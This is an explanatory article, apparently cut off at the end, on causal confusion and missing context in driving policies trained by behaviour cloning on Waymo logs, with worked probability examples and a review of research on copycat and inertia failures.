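# Causal confusion and missing context in driving policies trained on one vehicle's recordings

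## What do driving logs record, and how are policies trained on them?

Causal confusion is an error in imitation learning in which a policy comes to rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. A policy is a program that turns a description of a situation into an action. In automated driving, the error arises because most training data comes from cars that record only what their own sensors can reach, while other drivers react to what they can see from where they are. If another driver brakes for an obstacle outside the recording car's view, the recording includes the braking but not the obstacle that caused it.

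A driving log records a traffic scene as captured by one vehicle's sensors. It is usually reduced to a map, the states of the traffic signals and the tracks of the road users. The vehicle carrying the sensors is the logging vehicle, or ego vehicle, and all other road users in the log are surrounding agents. Developers train two kinds of policy on these logs. A planner drives the ego vehicle, while a traffic simulator moves all the road users in a virtual scene so that developers can test a planner without putting a car on the road.

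### From sensors to tracks

Much of the research uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo released in 2021. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues describe the dataset in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They searched a far larger set of recordings for merges, lane changes, turns across traffic, close encounters and strong accelerations, and kept over 100,000 20-second segments. The dataset contains more than 570 hours of driving on 1,750 km of road in six US cities.

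Suppose that in one of these segments the logging vehicle waits at a junction while a van on the crossing street passes behind a parked bus. The vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points ten times a second, with one point for each spot where a pulse hit a surface. The lidar records points on the van before and after it passes behind the bus, but none while the bus blocks the line of sight.

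Waymo labels this material afterwards, on large computers and without time pressure. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. A detector puts a three-dimensional box around each vehicle or pedestrian in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes over time into one track per object. The software then uses all the points in each track to correct the boxes. For a parked car, it merges the points from every frame and fits a single box. For a moving one, it slides a window along the track and places each box using frames from before and after that moment. On selected test segments, the resulting labels were as good as those of human annotators, or slightly better. The comparison covers only how well the boxes fit objects in the sensor data, so it doesn't measure how much of the street the sensors missed.

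The tracker determines how the log records the van behind the bus. Liu and Caesar (2023) point out in *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence* that Waymo's published pipeline ends a track after a set number of frames without a matching detection. The van may therefore reappear in the log as a new vehicle. Their method, tested on another driving dataset, nuScenes, compares the track that ended with tracks that began later. It scores each pair by how well the motion fits and whether the lanes connect them, joins the best matches, and fills the gap with estimated positions. A computer in the car could not do this in real time, because it requires later observations. The method also needs detections before and after the gap, so this kind of labelling cannot add a cyclist who stayed hidden behind the bus for the whole segment.

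The finished log records each object's velocity and the centre, heading and size of its box every tenth of a second. A flag marks the steps at which the object was too far away or too hidden to be measured. The map contains lane centres, lane boundaries and road edges, drawn as lines, as well as crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps. Each traffic signal is meant to come with its state and the lanes it controls. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown, mainly because a car's cameras capture only the lights that face its own approach. The van driver on the crossing street may have stopped for a red light that isn't in the log. A log has incomplete context when it records an action but not the circumstance that caused it.

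The box format also loses information. A driver slows before a blind corner because a building hides the side street. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) use this case in *AutoWorld* to argue that boxes and map lines are a lossy compression of the sensor data, since they record the slowing but not the obstructed view.

The motion that the log does contain is also in some doubt. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with robotaxi trips they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023. Short gaps between vehicles and abrupt braking were rarer in Waymo's data. Offline smoothing is a plausible reason, but the two sets also differ in city, year and driving software, and the comparison cannot separate these factors. The logging vehicles were self-driving cars, so the ego tracks mostly show how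 Waymo's software drove before 2021. Examples of human driving have to come from the surrounding agents, which the log covers less well. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) start from this imbalance in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, noting that the log is rich around the ego vehicle but patchy around other agents.

For training, Waymo cuts the 20-second segments into overlapping scenes of 91 time steps at 10 Hz, with ten past steps (about 1 second), the current step and 80 future steps (8 seconds). *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports 486,995 such scenes for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing, all from the same 103,354 segments.

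### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn from these scenes is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The policy receives the recent tracks, the map and the signal states as context, and training raises the probability it assigns to the recorded action. The log contains positions but no pedal or steering commands, so developers usually compute the action from the change in position and heading between steps. Demonstrations are plentiful because any road user with a usable track can serve as a demonstrator, and 46% of the scenes contain more than 32 agents.

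Let $c_i$ be the context at the $i$-th recorded moment, $a_i$ the recorded action, and $\pi_\theta$ a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Behaviour cloning looks for the parameters that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid c_i).$$

The loss penalises the policy at each of the $N$ recorded moments, and the penalty is larger when the policy gave a lower probability to what the driver actually did. This loss applies to a choice among discrete actions. For continuous commands, developers often minimise the squared difference between the policy's output and the recorded action instead, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

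With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the frequencies in the log. If drivers stopped in three out of ten cases with a given recorded context, the policy with the lowest loss stops with probability 0.3 in that context. The loss does not depend on why the drivers stopped, so a feature that helps predict the action lowers it whether or not that feature influenced the driver.

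### Planners and traffic simulators

Planners and traffic simulators can share this objective, and even the same network, but Montali and colleagues distinguish them by their outputs and goals. A planner produces motion that one vehicle can physically follow, and that should be safe, comfortable and make progress. A simulator moves cars, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 128 of them in Waymo's challenge, and should reproduce the range of behaviour in real traffic. The challenge therefore scores realism by using the simulated futures to estimate how probable the recorded one is.

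Developers have two older alternatives to learned simulators. They can replay the log, but the surrounding cars then keep to their recorded paths even if the car under test gets in their way, which makes them look far more aggressive than real drivers. Or they can control the surrounding cars with a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car in front, but this traffic yields too readily.

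Many recent simulators borrow their design from language models, but predict the next piece of movement, or token, instead of the next piece of text. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cuts all recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and selects a representative set as its vocabulary; the version that Wang and colleagues use has 2,048 tokens. A token might represent going straight at walking pace or bearing slightly left while slowing. The software then rewrites each recorded track as a sequence of the closest-fitting tokens. Behaviour cloning trains the network to predict an agent's next token from its earlier ones, the nearby road and the neighbouring agents.

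To run the simulator, developers give it the first second of a logged scene. For each agent the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities. It moves all the agents by their half-second pieces, adds the new positions to the history and starts again. Sixteen rounds make one rollout of 8 seconds, and a different random seed gives a different future. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, write a single round as

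$$\pi_\theta(a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n \mid h_t, M) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_t^j \mid h_t, M),$$

where $a_t^j$ is the token of agent $j$ at step $t$, $h_t$ the recent history of all $n$ agents, and $M$ the map and signals. The product means that the agents choose independently within a round. Two cars that reach a merge together cannot take account of each other's move until the next round. Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023), in *Trajeglish*, avoid this by drawing the agents' tokens one after another, so that each choice can depend on those already made in the same step.

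Both designs use one shared description of the scene for every agent, and during training that description is the log. The model therefore has to predict the van driver's next move from what the logging vehicle recorded, not from what the van driver could see. Where the log has no measurement of an agent, Philion and colleagues use zeros.

### Open loop, closed loop and two sources of error

In an open loop, the policy's output has no effect on its next input. If the policy steers 10 cm too far to the left, its next input is still what the car recorded from the middle of its lane. Behaviour cloning trains policies in an open loop, and any test that compares predictions with the log step by step is also open-loop.

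In a closed loop, the policy's actions determine its next inputs. If its steering leaves the car 10 cm off centre, the policy has to steer back from there or the car will drift further.

Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives. Competent drivers seldom straddle a lane line, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover from doing so. A policy that drifts onto a line is therefore more likely to make another mistake, and the errors compound over a rollout.

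A hidden common cause, or confounder, is an unrecorded factor that influences both the driver's action and some recorded feature, making them correlate. For example, when an ambulance approaches from behind, its siren makes both the driver and the car in front pull over. In a log without sound, the driver seems to be copying the car in front.

Rahmani and colleagues list both covariate shift and causal confusion as reasons why cloned agents behave unrealistically once a simulation departs from the recording. The two can occur together, but covariate shift arises in situations that the data hardly covers, while causal confusion from a hidden common cause can mislead a policy even in situations that the data covers thousands of times.

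### Three views of the same street

*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) studies driving policies whose inputs differ from the human driver's. It describes these differences with observation functions. An observation function $O$ maps the true state of the world, $s$, to the information a particular observer has about it. The paper uses one function for the expert and one for the imitator, but for driving logs it helps to distinguish three.

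The human driver acted on $O_{\text{human}}(s)$, everything seen and heard from the driver's seat. The log contains $O_{\text{log}}(s)$, the scene recorded from the logging vehicle's position and labelled offline. Behaviour cloning pairs the driver's action with $O_{\text{log}}(s)$. When the policy runs, it receives a third version, $O_{\text{run}}(s)$, which depends on how the policy is used. A planner on the road works from live sensor data, without the later frames that improved the labels, and may fail to detect objects that are present. A policy in a traffic simulator receives the complete scene, so if its input shows no vehicle behind a bus, none is there.

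| Circumstance | Human driver at the time | Driving log | Policy when it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren or horn | Hears it | No entry | No input, unless the car has microphones |
| Van in the driver's view but hidden from the logging vehicle | Sees it | No entry | Planner: may miss a van that exists. Simulator: no van exists |
| Cyclist in the driver's blind spot but in the logging vehicle's view | Misses the cyclist | Has a track | Receives the cyclist's position if the sensors or the simulated scene include it |
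| Red light on the crossing street | Sees it when approaching on that street | Often missing or unknown | Planner on that street: its own cameras can capture the light. Simulator: has only the state stored with the scene |
| Car that first comes into sensor range after the simulation's starting point | May see it earlier or later | Has a track from then on | Simulator in Waymo's challenge: the car never appears |

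The car in the last row is missing because the challenge simulates only agents that have a valid measurement when the simulation begins. Montali and colleagues withhold the recorded future of the test scenes, so entrants cannot know that the car is about to arrive.

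## How does a missing cause teach a policy the wrong lesson?

Suppose a mattress lies in the road just past the brow of a hill. The driver of a grey car reaches the top, sees it and brakes. The logging vehicle is still climbing, so the hill hides the mattress from its lidar, and it turns into a side street before reaching the top. Its log therefore shows the grey car slowing to a stop with no visible cause. Wang and colleagues base their account of faulty traffic simulators on cases like this.

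Behaviour cloning treats this moment like any other example. The context is a clear road and the action is braking, so training raises the probability of braking on a clear road. Nothing in the example is false, since the grey car did brake and the log shows nothing in front of it. More generally, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) explains that when imperfect logging omits variables the expert can use, their absence can causally confuse the imitator.

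### What cloning learns

Let $x$ be the recorded context, $a$ the action and $u$ the unrecorded cause, with $u=1$ if a hidden obstacle lies ahead and $u=0$ if none does. The driver saw the obstacle and chose according to $p(a\mid x,u)$. The log contains $x$ and $a$ but not $u$. For a given context, the average cloning loss over many examples is

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid x)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x) = H\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

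The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable drivers are to someone who knows only $x$, and training cannot change it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy is from the recorded frequencies, and it is zero only when the two agree. This is why the best possible clone reproduces those frequencies, $p(a\mid x)$. The law of total probability splits them up as

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_u p(a\mid x,u)\,p(u\mid x).$$

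The factor $p(a\mid x,u)$ describes how drivers respond to what is in front of them. The factor $p(u\mid x)$ describes the recording: it is the share of logged scenes resembling $x$ that contain a hidden obstacle. This share depends on the sensors' range and where the logging vehicle was, as well as on how common obstacles are. The clone learns the combined result and cannot separate the two factors.

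*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the same result for any learner that sees less than its teacher, and calls it policy averaging. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The learner sees only the nearest squares, so it learns to step left or right with equal probability until one of the ends comes into view. The teacher never wanders like this, so averaging over hidden circumstances can produce behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

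### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Take all the moments at which a log shows a car with nothing in front of it. In 5% of them an unrecorded obstacle lies ahead. Drivers brake in 90% of the cases with an obstacle and in 1% of the cases without one, perhaps because they are looking for an address. The clone then brakes with probability

$$0.90\times 0.05 + 0.01\times 0.95 = 0.0545.$$

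On a road that is truly clear the right figure is 1%, so the clone brakes more than five times too often there.

An 8-second rollout takes 16 such decisions per car. If the clone makes each decision independently, the chance of at least one braking action is $1-(1-0.0545)^{16}$, or about 59%. At the correct rate of 1% it would be about 15%. A single half-second of braking is much less than a full stop, but a small error per decision is enough to put braking in most of the rollouts.

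Testing the clone on more logs would not expose the error, because those logs omit obstacles at the same rate. The clone's average loss on these scenes, using natural logarithms, is 0.212. A policy that braked with the correct probability for a clear road would score 0.260, about 23% worse. A developer comparing the two by this measure would therefore pick the clone, even though it brakes unnecessarily on clear roads.

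### Two meanings of absence

When a log has no obstacle in front of a car, either the road was clear or the sensors missed something. In a complete scene, the same input can only mean that the road is clear. The correct policy for the simulator is

$$p_{\mathrm{run}}(a\mid x)=\sum_u p(a\mid x,u)\,p_{\mathrm{run}}(u\mid x),$$

with $p_{\mathrm{run}}(u=1\mid x)=0$ where the log had 5%. Drivers' responses have not changed and neither has $x$. Only the meaning of the empty space in $x$ has.

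Hospital records contain the same ambiguity. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, many of them presumably at pharmacies or mass vaccination sites that did not report to the hospital. A blank could therefore mean "unvaccinated" or "vaccinated elsewhere". If the hospital added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the meaning of a blank would change even though the patients' health had not, and a model trained on the old records would interpret the new ones incorrectly.

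Zhou and colleagues show that when the meaning of blanks changes, the best prediction for an identical input changes, which does not happen under covariate shift. The problem reduces to covariate shift if each value comes with a marker that distinguishes "missing" from "truly zero" and the omissions are random or depend only on information that is always recorded.

Driving logs flag the time steps at which a tracked object has no measurement. For traffic lights, Yan and colleagues distinguish signals whose state the dataset lists as unknown from signals it doesn't list. The mattress has no entry in the log, so it can't have a flag.

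Marking which regions of space the sensors can see would cover such cases. *Learning by Watching* (2021), which trains a driving policy by imitating surrounding vehicles as well as the ego vehicle, adds a visibility encoding to the input to handle occlusion and differing viewpoints. With this information, a policy could learn to brake at the 1% rate when the sensors had a clear view of an empty road, and more often when they had no clear view.

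Two difficulties would remain in a simulator. First, whether the log omits an object can depend on the object's own unrecorded properties, and then the guarantee no longer applies. For example, a low object disappears behind the brow of a hill partly because it is low. Second, logs almost never contain a scene in which everything is visible, so a developer who marked the whole simulated scene as visible would give the policy an input unlike any in its training data.

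### Features that stand in for the cause

So far the clone has treated all apparently clear scenes alike. A real network receives many other features, and any that varies with the hidden obstacle helps it predict braking. A feature that helps predict braking without causing it is a proxy.

Recent slowing is the most obvious proxy. A driver who sees the mattress brakes for several seconds, so a car that was slowing half a second ago is probably still slowing. Recent slowing in the log is therefore a reliable clue to a hidden obstacle. Similarly, a car in front pulling over is a proxy for an unrecorded siren. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the same kind of example with car horns.

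Distance from the logging vehicle is a less obvious cue. Suppose half of the apparently clear moments come from cars near the logging vehicle, where 1% conceal an obstacle, and half from cars far away, where 9% do. The overall share is still 5%, but the clone learns to brake with a probability of 1.9% near the logging vehicle and 9.0% far from it, even though no driver in the log braked because of that distance. The network doesn't need distance as an explicit input. Fewer tracks are recorded farther from the logging vehicle, so the network can infer distance from the number of neighbours.

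Wang and colleagues train on at most 32 agents per scene, all within 100 m of the ego vehicle. This excludes the most poorly observed drivers, but drivers near the 100 m limit may still be reacting to things beyond it. If distance acts as a proxy, unexplained braking in simulation should be more common far from the ego vehicle's position. Developers could check this by sorting the braking events by distance.

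Missing information can also make two drivers' actions look coordinated for no apparent reason. Philion and colleagues note that logs generally omit turn signals and eye contact, and that a short recording leaves out whatever happened before it began. If two drivers made eye contact to settle who would go first, the log would include their movements but not the eye contact that explains them. The researchers judge the effect to be weak in general, but think it may matter in rare cases.

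A policy that relies heavily on a proxy can become less responsive to the cause itself. Zhou and colleagues describe an extreme case with two features that carry the same information. The first is almost always missing during training, while the second is almost always missing during deployment. The best linear predictor for the training data puts all its weight on the second feature, so in deployment it does no better than guessing the average. Similarly, if driving logs usually miss obstacles but record other cars slowing near them, a policy trained on those logs might brake when nearby cars slow but react too little to an obstacle that a developer places in plain sight.

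### How one braking action leads to the next

During a rollout, the policy's input history increasingly consists of its own actions instead of those of a driver who saw the road. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with a car approaching a yellow light. In the demonstrations, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, so the learner relies on it. Once the learner brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input and it brakes again. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites driving results that fit this account. Policies given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better but drove worse.

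When a model can't see the cause of an expert's actions, it can mistake its own actions for evidence about that cause. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and opens that box, so someone who watches the expert open box 1 can correctly conclude that the prize is there. A model trained on such games then picks a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked. The true chance is one half, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about the boxes.

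The same reasoning applies to the braking example. Assume that any obstacle stays in place for the whole rollout, that drivers make each half-second choice independently once they know whether it is there, and that the clone takes its earlier actions into account. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities for a clone on a road that is in fact clear.

| The clone's actions so far | Implied probability of a hidden obstacle | Probability that it brakes next |
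|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5.45% |
| Braked once | 83% | 74% |
| Braked twice | 99.8% | 90% |
| Drove on once | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The correct entries would be 0% and 1% in every row. After braking once by chance, the clone behaves much like a driver who has seen the mattress.

Both clones brake the same amount on average, but memory concentrates the braking in fewer rollouts. The clone without memory brakes at least once in 59% of rollouts, usually only briefly. The clone with memory does so in 19%, close to the correct 15%. But in about 5% of rollouts it brakes at nearly every step, on average 14 times out of 16, and would come to a halt on an empty road. If a scene contains ten cars driven by this clone and they behave independently, the chance that at least one stops this way is about 40%.

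Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, trace the error to one factor in a formula. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, made up of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$. A cloned policy in effect computes

$$p(u\mid h_t)\propto p(u)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} p(a_i\mid s_i,u)\,p(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,u).$$

The factor $p(a_i\mid s_i,u)$ measures how well each past action fits an expert who knew $u$. It belongs in the formula when an expert chose the actions. When the policy chose them, the correct calculation uses only $p(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,u)$, which measures how well the world's response fits $u$.

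The damage from the extra factor depends on how strongly feedback from the environment corrects the clone. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with five levers, one of them special. The expert knows which one it is and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The special lever gives a reward with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. If the clone pulls a lever at random and gets no reward, the probability that this lever is the special one should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the clone counts its own pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because its own choice outweighs the bad result. In a similar game, Swamy and colleagues found settings in which the clone was still pulling its first lever after 2,000 attempts. Small changes in the reliability of the expert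 or of the feedback determined whether it recovered.

A traffic simulator gives weak feedback of this kind. A simulated car moves according to its token whether or not an obstacle is ahead, so its own motion can't show that the obstacle isn't there. The best evidence would come from other cars driving through the supposed location at full speed, but a quiet road may have no other cars.

The same error can make a policy too bold. Vuorio and colleagues describe drivers who slow down for invisible ice because they have heard the weather forecast. A cloned policy without the forecast may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. The last row of the table shows the same effect: after the clone has driven on for half a second, the implied probability of an obstacle drops from 5% to 0.5%, although the clone has received no new information about the road. In a simulator the lower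 figure happens to be closer to the truth, but on a real road, where the obstacle may exist, it would lead the car to drive with too little caution.

### More data and random omissions

More logs of the same kind would not remove the error. The estimated braking rate would converge on 5.45%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points after 1,000 apparently clear moments and about 0.02 after a million. Spencer and colleagues argue that much of what others call causal confusion is ordinary covariate shift, but they accept that a truly unobserved cause leads to poor performance even with unlimited data.

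Larger datasets may still improve a simulator in other respects. Philion and colleagues thought their model was severely short of data, because a network with 35 million parameters was only beginning to outperform one with 15 million on the Waymo dataset. More recordings would help such a model with rare manoeuvres and unusual junctions. They would bring the braking rate down to 1% only if they showed what the old recordings missed, for instance from a different viewpoint.

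The pattern of the omissions matters as well as their number. Real omissions cluster behind buses, beyond hill crests and at the limit of sensor range, so the clone's errors cluster too, and features of the scene become proxies for the missing obstacles. If software instead deleted obstacles at random from a complete record, and obstacles were equally common everywhere, a hidden obstacle would be equally likely in every apparently clear scene. The clone would then brake slightly too often in all of them, and distance from the logging vehicle would not help it predict braking.

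Zhou and colleagues show that random omissions from the data affect a linear model much like regularisation, a penalty that shrinks the weights the model gives to its inputs. A linear policy would therefore respond too weakly even to the obstacles in its log. A more flexible policy can avoid this, because a recorded obstacle is nearly always real and drivers brake for it 90% of the time.

For random omissions, they also derive a correction that doesn't require knowing how much is missing. It compares how often each feature appears in the training data and in the data the model receives in use. This comparison is uninformative for a simulation that starts from a logged scene, because the simulation contains only the objects in the log. Hidden objects are absent from the simulated world, so they never come into view.

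### When it is right to infer a hidden hazard

Unlike a traffic simulator, a planner on a real road may face a real mattress. If the grey car ahead brakes on an apparently clear road, the probability of an obstacle rises from 5% to 83%, using the example's figures. This time a driver who could see over the hill chose to brake, so the planner should slow down. Training it to ignore other drivers' unexplained braking would make it more dangerous.

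Methods for finding hidden road users rely on this inference, and Yan and colleagues apply it to traffic lights. If a car approaches the stop line fast and without slowing, its light is probably green. They used such evidence, together with the standard rules of signal timing, to fill in and correct signal states, which reduced the estimated rate of red-light running in the Waymo dataset from 15.7% to 2.9%. Part of the drop comes from the method itself, which looks for signal states that agree with how the cars moved, but the original rate is hard to believe.

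Copying the average is a poor way even for a planner to handle a hazard it cannot see. A careful driver who cannot see over the brow slows down a little every time, whereas the clone in the example brakes about once in 18 apparently clear moments and otherwise drives on as if the road were certainly empty.

This caution also complicates the standard for simulators. The program running a simulated scene has access to all of it, but a human driver in that scene would still have blind spots. Real drivers slow down before a brow whether or not anything lies beyond it, and a realistic simulator should reproduce this. In the formula, such caution is part of $p(a\mid x,u)$ for both $u=0$ and $u=1$, so the correct braking rate near a brow may be well above 1%. The error is only the additional braking that comes from drivers who had actually seen an obstacle. When a log shows a car slowing near the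 top of a hill, the driver may have seen an obstacle or may just have been cautious, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the tracks alone.

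## Is this the same causal confusion that was described in 2019?

It is only partly the same. The name comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, where the data contains both what the expert reacted to and a second feature that misleads the learner. The grey car's log contains misleading features, such as recent slowing, but not the mattress.

### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two networks that learn to drive from camera images. Network A gets images of the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B gets the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. In the recordings the light and the brake nearly always go together, so A learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks predict the recorded actions well. On the road, B brakes for a pedestrian but A doesn't, because the light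 stays off until A has braked.

The additional information makes the policy worse. The brake light shows that the driver was braking a moment ago, and such a driver is usually still braking, so the light predicts the action without causing it. The researchers write the correct target as $p(a\mid do(x))$, the expert's response when someone sets the features by hand instead of letting earlier driving produce them. The driver would brake if a pedestrian stepped into the road, but not if a passenger switched on the light.

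"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" (2019) tested how seeing the expert's previous action affects a policy, using a simulated hill-climbing car, a simulated one-legged robot and three Atari games. Some policies received the previous action as input, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the game screen, and others didn't. All of them predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The policies without the previous action approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the previous action had a lower prediction error but a worse score.

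The driving results mentioned earlier, which de Haan and colleagues cite, come from an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The two policies had the same architecture, but only one received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
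| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spread in collisions is wide. The experiment also doesn't show how the network used the past positions, so the results fit the causal explanation but don't rule out others.

### Choosing among causal graphs

The 2019 remedy treats the true causes as an unknown subset of the recorded features. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible subsets, and each corresponds to a causal graph with arrows from those features to the action. Let $G$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones that marks the features in the subset. A single network represents all the candidate policies:

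$$\pi_G(x)=f_\phi([x\odot G,\;G]).$$

The product $x\odot G$ sets every feature outside the subset to zero. During training the program draws a new $G$ at random for each example, so the network learns to act on any subset.

The researchers cannot tell from the recordings alone which subset is right, so they collect new evidence in the second stage. They either run candidate policies and record their total reward, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates' actions differ most. They then use a linear regression to estimate how much each feature helps or harms, which avoids testing every subset. Pong, with 30 features, has more than a billion subsets.

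On the hill-climbing car and the robot, the researchers used trial runs to identify the true causes within tens of episodes. Expert queries also worked on these two tasks, but not on the Atari games. The method requires features that keep causes and distractions separate. When the researchers scrambled the car's inputs so that each number mixed causes with distractions, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

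### Cars that stay stopped and policies that repeat themselves

Codevilla, López and colleagues found a similar failure in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Their policy receives one camera image and the car's speed. A car standing at a red light is nearly always still standing a moment later, so the network learns to associate zero speed with no throttle. Once the car has stopped, it may not start again, which they call the inertia problem.

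The share of test drives that failed in this way rose with the amount of training data. Codevilla and colleagues explain that additional hours of driving consist mostly of common behaviour, so variety grows too slowly. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image made it rely less on the speed reading, though some cars still failed to restart. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the change raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

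In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe the more general copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, makes ten decisions a second and then drives off. A policy that always repeats the previous action makes one mistake in about 300 decisions on this recording, but if it were driving the car, it would never leave the junction.

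A year later, in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave a rough condition for when cloning prefers to copy:

$$E^{*}>\varepsilon_{CP}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{CP}$ is the share of recorded moments at which the expert's action changes unpredictably, with each missed change counted as an error of 1. $E^{*}$ is the error on the same recordings of the policy that would drive best. In the red-light example, $\varepsilon_{CP}$ is about 0.3%, so a good driver whose actions differed from the recording by 1% on this measure would have a higher error than the copier.

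In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether a driving policy was copying the previous action. The policy received the current CARLA image and six earlier ones, but no speed reading. The researchers selected moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. The policy then stopped in 40.88% of cases, although the researchers saw no reason for it to stop. A network they designed to keep the previous action out of its memory stopped in 16.18%.

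This test shows that the policy relies on its history, but not why. Freezing the images also hides the movement of other cars, which may justify some caution. When a log doesn't record every obstacle, a car stopped on an apparently clear road often has a reason to be there, so a policy that had learned the recorded frequencies perfectly would also stop in this test.

### What removing a feature can achieve

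Wen and colleagues (2020) point out that all the 2019 tests were copycat cases, because de Haan and colleagues had themselves added the previous action to the policy's input. In such cases, a better cue is available to the policy. For example, masking the dashboard light leaves the pedestrian as the best remaining predictor of braking in the image.

Masking features in the log of the grey car leaves the policy with no mattress to react to. Let $x_S$ be any subset of the recorded features from which the policy can still tell that the road looks clear. The best clone using that subset brakes with probability $p(\text{brake}\mid x_S)$, and its average over the apparently clear moments in the log is

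$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{brake}\mid x_S)\big]=p(\text{brake})=0.0545.$$

The average braking rate stays at the 5.45% of the earlier example, whichever features the developer keeps. For instance, removing the feature for distance from the logging vehicle spreads the unnecessary braking evenly over near and distant cars, but doesn't lower the average to 1%, the correct rate for a road known to be clear. The graph method would search its $2^n$ candidates and find the least harmful one, but none of them would be the correct policy.

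*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that compresses a bird's-eye view of the scene into 128 variables and keeps those whose past improves the prediction of the car's speed, a criterion known as Granger causality. The method kept two variables and cut failures from inertia by more than 75% in the CARLA simulator. The paper states explicitly that the test identifies true causes only if the data includes every variable that may influence the speed. If the data omits the mattress, the slowing of a nearby car would also improve the prediction, so the test could accept this proxy as a cause.

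Codevilla and colleagues noted the other side of this trade-off in 2019. A system that drives from an explicit list of causes, such as traffic lights, avoids the inertia problem in theory. But the list may omit some obstacles, and the policy can't recover an object the detector missed. Driving logs reduced to boxes and map lines carry the same risk.

### Motion history can mislead and inform at once

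Both forms of confusion involve the motion history, which reveals the previous action but may also be the only evidence of something missing from the current input. Wen and colleagues (2021) separated these effects by running the same CARLA test with and without a speed reading. The figures are the shares of test drives completed in dense traffic.

| Input | Current image only | Current and six earlier images |
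|---|---|---|
| Speed included | 42.7% | 33.0% |
| Speed withheld | 9.2% | 25.7% |

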